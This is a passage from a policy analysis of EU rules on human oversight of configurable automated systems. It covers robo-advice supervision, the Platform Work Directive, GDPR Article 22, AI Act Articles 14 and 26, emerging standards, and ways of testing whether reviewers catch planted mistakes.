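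These reviews included ordinary banks, but the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looked specifically at automated services, under the rules that applied before MiFID II. The FCA's *Automated investment services* covers seven online portfolio managers, which together had over half of their market, and three firms that gave advice only through automated channels. Many of the portfolio managers did not properly evaluate clients' knowledge, aims or capacity for loss, and some never asked about knowledge because they thought their service suited everybody. Most could not show that their client information was up to date. At the advice firms, advisers sometimes intervened in the automated process without recording what they did, so the firms would have had difficulty showing afterwards that the advice was suitable. The FCA says many firms made significant changes after it wrote to them.

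ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission sent a deficiency letter to nearly every automated adviser it examined. According to Advisor.ca, many were not testing whether their platforms' advice fit clients' investment objectives, which is the basic check that the rule works.

An outsider can test automated investment advice without seeing the algorithm. For its *Robo advice 2021 Report* (2021), the investor group BETTER FINANCE posed as clients on 18 platforms in Europe and elsewhere. The proposals for the same fictional baby boomer ranged from low-risk to highly risky portfolios. Reasonable disagreement between advisers can hardly explain such a wide range for one person's savings. A supervisor could use the same method to find platforms that need a closer look, although it doesn't show which ones are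 wrong.

Most of this evidence predates the current guidelines. ESMA (2026) published the results of a newer joint review in May, but that review concerned clients' sustainability preferences. It covered 245 firms, according to iason's *ESMA Promotes Proportionate Supervision of MiFID II Sustainability Requirements* (2026). The older reviews suggest that overseeing the rule is feasible but that firms often do it badly. They give little reason to think that approving every recommendation would have worked better, because many of the faults lay in what firms asked clients and how they used the answers.

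### When the adviser uses AI

*On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the provision of retail investment services* (ESMA, 2024) explains how the existing rules apply to AI. A firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA expects firms to check the information that goes into an AI system and to run sufficiently frequent checks afterwards on what reaches clients. Firms should test algorithms for accuracy, fairness and reliability in different market conditions, and record the data sources, the algorithms and any changes over time. They also need controls on employees' use of tools such as ChatGPT without management's knowledge.

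Few firms seem to use AI for automated advice so far. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) covers 728 survey responses. Firms reported 836 uses of AI, only two of which were robo-advice. ESMA saw no apparent high-risk uses under the AI Act and considered the existing financial rules fit for purpose for now. About 44% of the responses came from Portugal and Malta, so the figures are only a rough guide to the whole EU.

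Most experience with automated advice therefore probably comes from systems that follow fixed rules. A simple scoring table may not be an AI system under the Act, whose definition requires a system to infer how to generate its output. The AFM urges caution with self-learning algorithms. If a language model chose the portfolio, running all 1,331 combinations once would prove much less, because the same scores could lead to different advice the next day.

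### What a hiring tool could borrow

The retailer with forty recruiters could adopt two safeguards from investment firms, in addition to the tested ranges, records and stop function it already needs. The software could flag contradictory settings, such as when a recruiter advertises an entry-level job but gives experience 70% of the weight. New weights could also take effect only from the next vacancy, much as a new client profile takes effect only after a cooling-off period. Both would be consistent with Article 14, though ESMA's guidelines interpret financial law and do not determine what the AI Act requires.

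Human contact for exceptional cases is harder to copy in other settings, such as recruitment. An investor answers the questions herself, receives the advice and bears any loss, so she has both the information and a reason to ask for help. A help button for recruiters would not help a job applicant with an unusual career. The applicant would need a way to request a review herself, as people who work through online platforms can for some decisions.

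Investment advice is also a much narrower task. The software chooses from a short list of portfolios, whereas a personal agent may write messages, open files and reject people. Investment firms need a licence and their staff must meet standards of knowledge and competence, but an employer needs no licence to rank applicants. An investment firm can also compare a client's losses with the loss she said she could accept. The measure is imperfect, since a suitable portfolio can lose money and an unsuitable one can do well, but employers have no comparable measure for rejected applicants.

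The biggest difference between automated investment advice and AI systems that users configure is who writes the rule that produces the different results. ESMA tells firms not to give clients the impression that clients themselves decide which investments fit their risk profile. Clients supply facts about themselves, and the firm's rule turns those facts into a profile. The firm can examine that one rule, however many different results it produces. A recruiter who moves a slider changes part of the rule, and an employee who writes instructions for an agent may write most of it, so a test of the vendor's original rule covers much less of what the system does.

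An employer could get closer to the financial model by asking recruiters for facts instead of weights. A recruiter would enter the job's duties, the qualifications it legally requires and the training available, and an assessed rule would calculate the weights. Forty recruiters could still get forty different rankings, but an overseer would have only one rule to test. Recruiters would lose some freedom to decide what matters. They might also enter false facts to get the weights they want, so the employer would have to check a sample of entries against the jobs.

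## Platform work: people who review decisions on others' behalf

A job applicant who believes that a recruiter's settings treated her unfairly needs someone other than the recruiter to review her case. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, provides for this for couriers, drivers and others who get their work through an app. It requires digital labour platforms to explain automated decisions, review them on request and have enough competent people to oversee the systems. These people need not be the ones who chose the settings, so the directive is a useful model for delegated review, in which a central team or an outside body oversees many users' systems.

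In an invented delivery company, forty city managers each configure the same dispatch software. Each manager decides how much punctuality and customer ratings count when the software distributes shifts, and sets the rating below which it flags a courier for suspension. Jonas, a courier with an average rating of 4.5, would be flagged in one city but not in another. The Platform Work Directive covers any automated system that takes or supports decisions significantly affecting people's work, including their shifts, pay and accounts. It doesn't mention settings chosen by individual managers, so applying it to them is an inference. If the software is an AI system, it will often be high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III includes evaluating workers and allocating tasks based on their behaviour.

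### What platforms owe their workers

Under Article 10 of the directive, the company must oversee its systems and evaluate how their individual decisions affect couriers, including whether couriers receive equal treatment. It must repeat the evaluation at least every two years, involve workers' representatives and send them the results. It must also have "sufficient human resources" for this work. Like Article 26 of the AI Act, the directive requires reviewers to have competence, training and authority, expressly including authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. The AI Act gives overseers no equivalent protection, though a reviewer who keeps overturning a successful city manager's decisions may well need it.

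If reviewers find a high risk of discrimination, or a decision that infringed a worker's rights, the company must take steps to prevent more such decisions. Where appropriate, it must change the system or stop using it.

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to take an equally detrimental measure. The software may recommend a suspension, but a person must decide before it takes effect. The rule makes no exception for temporary suspensions, so the company could not let the software lock Jonas's account at 2 a.m. on suspicion of fraud and have someone review it in the morning. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five and a half full-time posts of 1,600 hours each. Forty city managers could hardly each arrange that, but they could share a central team.

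Under Article 11, an individual worker such as Jonas can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. He can then request a review, or a representative can do so for him where national law allows.

| What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Explain a decision | Without undue delay |
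| Give written reasons for a serious decision, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay | By the day the decision takes effect |
| Reply in writing to a request for review | Two weeks from receiving the request |
| Correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights | Two weeks from adopting the decision |
| Evaluate the effects of its systems | At least every two years |

The two-week periods start at different times. If Jonas asks for a review ten days after a suspension, the company has until day 24 to reply. But Article 11, read literally, requires it to correct an unlawful suspension by day 14. A company that waits for complaints will sometimes miss that date, so it has good reason to check serious decisions without being asked. If it cannot correct a decision, it must offer adequate compensation. Article 11 does not apply to workers who count as business users under the EU's 2019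 regulation on online platforms.

Individual settings make some of these duties more expensive. The company must tell couriers the main parameters of its decision-making systems and their relative importance, and inform them before it makes changes that affect working conditions. If all forty managers adjusted their weights every month, the company could have to announce 480 changes a year. It would also have used 960 versions between evaluations, which take place every two years. The company must consult workers' representatives about substantial changes, and the representatives may bring in an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for that expert, provided the cost is reasonable.

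### A deadline that most countries missed

Unlike the AI Act, a directive generally binds private companies only once a member state has written it into national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to do so. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported for EUobserver that only four had met the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive.

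A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted only three countries, not including Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The directive describes delegated review in detail, but companies have barely tried it, and nobody can yet say how many reviewers count as sufficient.

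### When a human signature is not enough

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people throughout the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

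In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber under this article and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. Uber's software had deactivated drivers because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned the years 2018 to 2022. CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, writes in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed them first. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

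In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "confirm". The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

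By the same reasoning, the dispatch software's recommendation to suspend Jonas might itself count as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it. This is an inference, because the judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another. The question mostly doesn't arise under the Platform Work Directive, because most of its duties also apply to decisions that a system only supports.

### One complaint and the whole system

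Reviewing Jonas's suspension and overseeing the dispatch software are different jobs, and a company can do one well while neglecting the other. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in which a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers by giving them less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A reviewer who checked a single case against that rule would have found nothing wrong, because the courier had missed a shift. Somebody had to question the rule itself to see the problem. But someone who studies only rules and averages will not discover that Jonas's phone lost its signal one Friday.

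Suppose one city manager's settings wrongly take shifts away from 200 couriers. Twenty of them complain, and the reviewers correct all twenty decisions. The other 180 couriers have still lost work, and the same thing will happen next month unless somebody changes the settings. The review team should therefore count its corrections by configuration. Twenty corrections in one city and none in the platform's other thirty-nine cities would suggest a problem with that city's settings.

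Complaints alone give a distorted picture, though. Couriers who speak the language poorly or fear losing their account will complain less often, and couriers are unlikely to complain about a shift they received by mistake. The team also needs a random sample of decisions, as the staffing agency did.

Reviews after the event also come too late to prevent the first loss of income. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts from outside the EU, but they support the directive's rule that a person should decide before an account is closed.

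### What a central team needs

Reviewers who receive only Jonas's file and the software's recommendation can check the facts but not the settings behind the decision. Like the overseer of the recruiters' rankings, they need those settings too, including any written instructions and the model version. If the system has a memory, they also need whatever it had stored about Jonas. The company can provide this more easily if it keeps work memory separate from private memory, as the engineering firm could.

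With these records, a reviewer can rerun Jonas's case under the default settings and those of the other cities. If he would have kept his account in 37 of the other 39 cities, the city manager's threshold is probably why he lost it. The reviewer then has grounds to ask the manager to explain the threshold, though the result doesn't prove that it is unfair.

Cases should reach the team in several ways, and the city manager should not be able to block any of them:

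- a courier or representative requests a review;
- the software proposes a measure that only a human may decide;
- a manager is unsure and refers the case;
- an automatic check finds an unusual result or a large departure from the default;
- the team draws the case at random.

In serious cases, reviewers could write down a provisional view before they see the recommendation, so that biased advice is less likely to sway them the way it swayed participants in the hiring experiment.

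Who can stop the software should depend on how widespread the problem is. Any reviewer could reverse a single decision or suspend one city's configuration, which would return that city to the default settings and leave the other thirty-nine running. Only a named team leader, or a deputy when the leader is off duty, could stop the software everywhere. The company also needs a plan for distributing shifts by hand, because without one the team leader will hesitate to stop the software on a Friday evening.

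An outside contractor could probably do this work. The directive refers to persons "charged by the digital labour platform" with oversight, and the AI Act refers to natural persons, but neither requires them to be employees. A contractor could spread the cost of a night shift over several small clients, and it would have no reason to favour any of the city managers. But it knows less about the couriers' work, and it depends on a client that can replace it. The directive's protection against dismissal would probably not help much if the company let the contract expire. To limit this pressure, the contract should run for a fixed term, pay for hours rather than closed cases, and forbid the company from terminating it because the contractor reverses too many decisions.

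The delivery company remains the deployer even if it outsources all the reviews, so it keeps all its duties under Article 26 of the AI Act, including assigning competent overseers and suspending the system when necessary. The contractor can carry out much of this work, but if its reviewers have no access to the settings, the company has failed in its duty. The contractor should not also choose the settings, because it would then be reviewing its own work.

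### How many systems one person can supervise

Companies that run driverless vehicles face a similar staffing problem when remote staff help cars out of situations that the software cannot resolve, such as a blocked lane. Suppose 100 cars each ask for help once every two hours and a request takes three minutes on average. The average workload is:

100 cars × 0.5 requests per hour × 0.05 hours = 2.5 busy operators

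Three operators would not be enough, because requests arrive at random and sometimes several come at once. According to the standard formula for call centres, about 70% of requests would have to wait. Six operators, or one for about every 17 cars, would bring this below 5%. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why one company's ratio is a poor guide to another's. The ratio needed depends on how often a system needs help, how long the help takes and how long the system can safely wait.

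Common software helps with the first two. An operator who knows how one car behaves near roadworks knows how they all behave there, and engineers can correct a recurring problem across the fleet with one update. If each car had its own instructions and memory, the operator would have to read them first. At nine minutes per request, the company would need 13 operators for the same service, or one for about eight cars. But when cars share software, one fault can make many of them send requests at once, which will overwhelm a team that is only large enough for random requests.

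The delivery company can leave most reviews until the next morning, so it can set staffing for them close to the average workload. It needs spare capacity for urgent suspensions and for stopping a configuration. A single ratio of reviewers to configurations would hide this difference.

### Reviewers who change nothing

A review team can exist on paper without affecting any decisions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that makes AI decision systems look safer than they are. Their main example is the phrase "human in the loop". A remotely supervised robot has a real loop, because sensors inform a person who sends instructions back to the machine. But when a colleague keeps someone in the loop, that person only receives information. A reviewer who gets a weekly list of suspensions is in the loop in this weaker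 sense and has no control over the decisions.

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that policies requiring human oversight assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the more serious danger is that officials will use the promise of oversight to justify flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

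The reviewer may then take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the machine and the organisation behind it. Delegated review of personalised systems could easily lead to this. The log records that a reviewer approved Jonas's suspension, but it does not record that she had three minutes and could not see the city manager's threshold.

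There is evidence that expertise alone does not stop people from relying too much on AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing ligament injuries from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *Humanwashing* cites a review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and others, which found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Combining them led to losses where the AI was better than the people and gains where it was not.

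A simple calculation helps explain that pattern. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, d the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reverse, and r the share of right decisions that they reverse by mistake. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × r

If 10% of the software's decisions are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, they can mistakenly reverse up to 5.6% of the right ones before they add more errors than they remove. If only 1% are wrong, the limit falls to 0.5%, so reviewers must make fewer mistakes to be useful when the software is more accurate. This calculation counts all errors equally, but a company may reasonably accept several unnecessary reversals to save one courier from losing his income by mistake. A courier's right to a human decision also doesn't depend on whether humans are more accurate.

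*Humanwashing* is mainly a conceptual argument with a research plan, so it does not show that well-organised review fails. Its questions about what reviewers can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect can help a company design a better team. Reviewers need the authority to reverse a decision without the city manager's consent, and a caseload that leaves time to read the settings. They also need feedback. A reviewer who reinstates Jonas should learn whether complaints about him continued, and one who upholds a suspension should hear if a court later overturns it.

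The company should then measure what the team changes. For each configuration, it could record the number of recommendations, the reversals and their reasons, the time spent per case and any later change to the settings. If reviewers reversed none of 2,000 real proposed suspensions, that would be suspicious unless they also caught the errors the company had planted to test them. But the company should not set a target for reversals, because reviewers could meet it by reversing decisions at random. It should also record what each reviewer could see and how much time she had, so that she isn't blamed for a badly designed job.

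### A promise to pay when the human check fails

A company that hires outside reviewers can check their training certificates but cannot easily tell whether they would catch a serious error. The reviewers' skill may also fade when the software is usually right. Bauer models one remedy, a contract in which the provider of human fallback promises to pay a penalty if that fallback fails. The model does not cover fines under the AI Act.

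A promise is credible in the model only if the provider can afford it and a court will enforce it. It must also be large enough to compensate the client on average, although the client can't prove every failure:

promised payment ≥ value of the job ÷ probability of proving a failure

If a job is worth €100,000 and the chance of proof is 85%, the payment must be at least about €118,000. The chance of proof falls if the AI that checks the work is built on the same model as the AI that produced it, because both tend to make the same mistakes. If this lowers the chance by two fifths, to 51%, the minimum payment rises to about €196,000.

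Both amounts exceed the client's loss, and courts do not always enforce such clauses. Since the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish* judgment of 2015, English courts have asked whether a penalty is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would recognise maintaining human skill as such an interest, but only if the market expects enough enforcement for the promise to be credible, so enforcement depends partly on whether the market expects it.

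In the calibration for England, the tipping point is an expectation that courts will enforce 1.77 times the loss. If companies expect twice the loss, courts enforce 2.38 times the loss on average, and expectations keep rising until they reach four times. If companies expect 1.5 times, courts enforce only 1.03 times on average, and expectations fall to plain compensation, at which no promise is credible.

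Insurance limits what a provider can afford to promise. In January 2026 insurers began to exclude generative AI from some cover. Bauer concludes that if such a withdrawal keeps affordable promises below the tipping point for long enough, the market falls back to plain compensation and stays there even after the insurance returns. A brief or mild withdrawal does no lasting damage. The companies can also write the contract differently, for instance with a price that depends on the result, so their loss is never greater than the cost of drafting such a contract.

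The results differ between countries that share the AI Act. In the calibration, negotiated contracts between companies can support large promises in Germany but not in Austria, because Austrian courts can reduce penalties.

A computer has checked the proofs behind the claim that the fall is irreversible, but Bauer acknowledges that no decided case supports the legal premise and that the figures are calibrated rather than estimated. Bauer also runs a compliance firm and has published a book that draws on this research. The model is therefore a weak basis for predicting what a particular court will enforce.

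Its point about shared models is useful even without the penalty clause. The delivery company could require its contractor to check the dispatch software with tools built on a different model. It may be able to verify this, because researchers whom Bauer cites sorted 58 models into families with 94% accuracy. The delivery company would receive the penalty, because it bought the review. Jonas would have to rely on the compensation that the directive promises him for his own losses, once his country has put the directive into law.

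## What EU authorities have said, and how they could judge an oversight design

The Platform Work Directive specifies who must review a decision about a courier and how quickly. The AI Act has no such detail for a ranking tool or a personal agent, so market surveillance authorities will have to judge whether a company oversees many configurations well enough. As of early December 2026, none appears to have published a view on this. Existing official material deals with related questions, and most of it is unfinished or non-binding.

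### Official material in December 2026

| Material | State | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Adopted, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Draft of May 2026 | Not binding, even when final |
| Guidelines on Article 25 and on the high-risk requirements | Planned | Not binding |
| AI Act Service Desk's answer on agents | Published, but preliminary | Not binding |
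| Template for fundamental rights impact assessments | Draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027 | Mandatory for some deployers once final |
| Standard on quality management | In effect since 14 October 2026 | Voluntary, with legal benefits |
| Standards on risk management, logging and human oversight | In development | None yet |
| Guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act | Published in July 2026 | Not binding, and about another law |

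The European Commission has issued guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system. It does not appear to have finalised its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, or to have issued guidelines on Article 25 or on the high-risk requirements. The last two would help most with configurable systems, because they could settle when a recruiter's settings turn her employer into a provider (Article 25) and how much an overseer must know about those settings (the high-risk requirements).

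The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a short answer on its AI Act Service Desk, a website for companies with questions about the law, states that agents are not a separate legal category, because the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. An agent that qualifies as high-risk must therefore meet the same requirements as any other high-risk system. The Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage". Its answer confirms that the engineering firm's personnel agents can fall under Article 14, but it doesn't help the firm decide whether 2,000 employees' agents are one system or many.

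Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers of Annex III systems, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. A public university would normally have to do this for its applicant-screening agents, but a retailer would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the draft template for this assessment follows the structure of Article 27, which includes a description of the human oversight measures. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. The duty applies from 2 December 2027.

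How often the university must update its assessment depends on what counts as a relevant change. If a thousand group leaders each rewrote their criteria twice a year and every rewrite counted, the university would have to update the assessment 2,000 times a year. It could avoid most of these updates by describing the permitted range of criteria in its first assessment and updating the assessment only when someone's criteria fall outside that range or the oversight measures change. This is an inference from the purpose of the assessment, and the university could ask the Commission to confirm it before the consultation closes.

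The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act suggests what useful guidelines on Article 25 of the AI Act could look like. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced guidance with flowcharts, 67 practical examples and an explanation of what a "substantial modification" of a digital product is. Schnurr had already recommended the draft guidance's test for software updates as a model. The AI Act defines a substantial modification differently, so the Commission could not adopt that test unchanged. But it could use the same format to work through the cases Schnurr left open, and one in which forty recruiters each choose different weights.

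### What a harmonised standard would change

Companies will probably get more detail from technical standards than from guidelines. A harmonised standard is a specification that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, an authority must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission says the authority then has the burden of proving that the system does not comply.

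According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, the presumption applies to Articles 9 to 15, and only as far as the standard covers them. A hiring vendor could benefit from it under Article 14, but the retailer could not use it to show that it had chosen competent overseers under Article 26. If the standard on human oversight does not cover users' settings, the vendor's presumption does not cover them either. Both points are inferences from the wording.

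CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for the standards, missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and its second of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The first one appeared in July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a standard on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that anyone can effectively oversee the product.

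CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify acceptable levels. The hiring vendor would therefore decide how far shortlisting rates may differ between groups before it blocks a weighting. An authority could check whether the vendor had set such a limit and applied it across the slider's whole range, but the standard would contain no figure to compare it with.

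The same draft defines foreseeable misuse to include intentional and unintentional behaviour by all relevant types of user. This supports the earlier inference that a provider who offers an empty text box must plan for careless and unfair instructions.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also dates from May. It has separate clauses on events that could indicate a substantial modification and events that help a deployer monitor the system. A new weight, a rewritten instruction or a different underlying model would be obvious candidates for either list. If the final standard includes them, logs would routinely contain the history of settings that an overseer needs, which a company currently has to request from its vendor.

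The standard on human oversight seems to be further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's register, lists prEN 18229-3, the part on transparency and human oversight, as a project approved in March 2026. The risk management draft still cites a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, so the committee has apparently split it since.

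Even a finished standard may leave the number of configurations to the provider. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the planned standard on accuracy contains metrics and methods but no thresholds, and the one on oversight could follow the same pattern. It also notes that most members of the committee come from industry, while civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. This makes the committee's division of the work worth watching, because a standard that requires little testing from vendors would leave more of it to employers. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for more openness in this process. If standardisation fails, the Commission can write binding "common specifications" itself.

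### Checklists and experiments

Until a standard exists, a company has to find its own way to show that its overseers are effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches, checklists and experiments. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained on automation bias. In an experiment, researchers measure whether overseers notice and correct bad outputs while working with the system for a set time.

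Checklists are cheap, but a company can tick every item and still have overseers who miss most mistakes. Experiments measure whether oversight is effective, which is the law's aim, but they need people with expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues want standards that combine the two, for instance by adding an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if the company justifies it afterwards. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not test either method in it.

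Checklists are currently the main way to assess human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* lists seven ways to verify human agency and oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. All seven are checks of processes or features, whereas for technical robustness the paper lists several tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks.

The retailer with forty recruiters could also run an experiment. For example, six overseers could each review 50 rankings, ten of which contain a planted mistake. Half the mistakes would be in rankings made with the vendor's default weights and half in rankings made with recruiters' own weights.

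| Settings behind the ranking | Planted mistakes | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's default | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Recruiters' own | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Total | 60 | 45 | 75% |

The total of 75% hides a weakness that exists only because the system is configurable. The retailer could then display each recruiter's weights next to the ranking and repeat the test with new cases. If the second rate rises to nearly 90%, the overseers had lacked information rather than skill. Six people are too few for a precise estimate, but the test could reveal a problem this large, which a checklist would not.

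The planted mistakes have to be ones everybody would recognise as wrong, such as a qualification the software counted twice. Langer and colleagues note that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so there may be no agreed answer to mark an overseer's judgement against. The retailer would still have to compare shortlisting rates between groups to detect subtle bias.

### Choosing which configurations to test

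No company can run such an experiment on a thousand configurations. A sensible selection would include the default, the most common configurations and those that change the most decisions. It should also include combinations from the middle of a range, since the worst case is not always at the extremes.

Some configurations should be chosen for examination at random, ideally by someone other than the vendor, to catch problems that nobody thought of. Suppose 5% of configurations have a defect that an examiner would recognise on sight. If a staffing agency has 1,000 configurations, 50 are defective, and she must examine 57 to be 95% sure of finding at least one. If a retailer has 40, two are defective, and she must examine 31 for the same certainty. Random selection therefore saves a lot of work in large organisations but little in small ones, where an authority might as well examine every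 configuration.

The company should write down how it will choose configurations before it sees any results. Otherwise it could test thirty, report the ten that went well and call them representative. Langer and colleagues warn about this kind of after-the-fact justification.

They also leave open how often a company should repeat its tests, but mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. The company could also repeat them after events that send a version back for review under tiered oversight, if those events affect many overseers. For example, a new scoring model justifies a new experiment because it changes what every overseer has to interpret, while one recruiter's move from 30% to 35% within a tested range doesn't justify one.

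### Questions for each design

The following questions are an inference from the Act's wording and the known weaknesses of each design. No authority has published such a list.

| Design | What an authority could ask | Articles | Evidence from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered oversight | How do you know that each configuration is in the right tier? | 6, 25 | A register with reasons, and checks of declared purposes against logged actions |
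| Tiered oversight | Is the review in each high-risk tier strong enough for its risks? | 14(3) | Faults found in samples, by configuration |
| Tiered oversight | Which changes bring a version back for review? | 26(5) | A list of triggers, and cases in which they led to a review |
| Standardised configurations | Which settings and combinations did the provider test? | 9, 11 | The test plan, all results and the reasons for the selection |
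| Standardised configurations | Can a user leave the tested range? | 14(2), 25 | Technical locks, and logs of attempts to get round them |
| Standardised configurations | Can the overseer see the settings behind an output? | 14(4)(a), (c) | The overseer's screen, and an experiment with planted mistakes |
| Delegated review | Can reviewers overrule the person who chose the settings? | 26(2) | Job descriptions or contracts, and actual reversals |
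| Delegated review | Do they see the settings, memory and model version? | 14(4)(a), (c) | Access rights and complete case files |
| Delegated review | How quickly can they stop one configuration? | 14(4)(e) | Times measured in drills |
| Approval by the user | Did the employer make this user the overseer and prepare her for it? | 26(2) | A written assignment, and training on the actions her agent proposes |
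| Approval by the user | Does she notice wrong proposals? | 14(4)(b), (d) | The share of planted mistakes she refuses |
| Approval by the user | Who protects people affected by her agent? | 14(2) | Records of a second reviewer who did not choose the settings |

With *tiered oversight*, an inspector would do well to start with the lowest tier, because nobody is applying the high-risk rules to a high-risk agent placed there by mistake. Authorities can evaluate a system even if its provider has classified it as not high-risk. The classification may also be uncertain. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. An inspector could pick thirty low-tier agents and compare each one's purpose in the register with what it did last month. A firm that recorded its reasons for each tier could at least show that a mistake was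 honest.

*Standardised configurations* produce the evidence that is easiest to check, because anyone can repeat the test. The inspector could choose a setting missing from the vendor's results, have the vendor run a few hundred old applications through it and compare the outcome with the vendor's own criteria. A vendor whose limits are sound would probably pass. But the retailer may have trouble answering the inspector's questions if its contract doesn't give it access to the vendor's tests.

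For *delegated review*, the inspector could choose five old decisions and ask a reviewer to explain each one from the file. If a file does not record the city manager's threshold on the day of the decision, the reviewer cannot explain that decision, however well trained she is. The inspector should also examine the stop function. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that an emergency stop works only if somebody has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and that returning to an earlier state requires a safe state to return to. The delivery company can put a city back on the default settings, but if the agent has already sent 200 rejections, the reset does not withdraw them. The company should therefore also show how it would find and correct decisions made before the stop.

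*Approval by the user* produces many records but little proof that the user is exercising oversight, so an authority could reasonably accept it only as one measure among several. Planted mistakes would show whether the user reads her agent's proposals, but not whether she would refuse an unfair ranking that suits her. The company would need the second reviewer for that.

### A strict and a proportionate reading

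How much of this evidence a company needs depends on how an authority reads Article 14. On a strict reading, the company needs separate evidence that a person can oversee each materially different version, meaning each version that leads to different decisions about people. On a proportionate reading, the company can meet the duty by overseeing the common design and its limits, if it also checks that users stay within those limits.

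Several phrases in Article 14 support the strict reading. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" while it is in use, and the recruiter uses her configured copy, not the version the vendor tested. Overseers must understand the system's relevant limitations, some of which come from the settings. They must also be able to override it "in any particular situation". The article is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and an unfair rule harms the applicants it excludes even if only one recruiter uses it.

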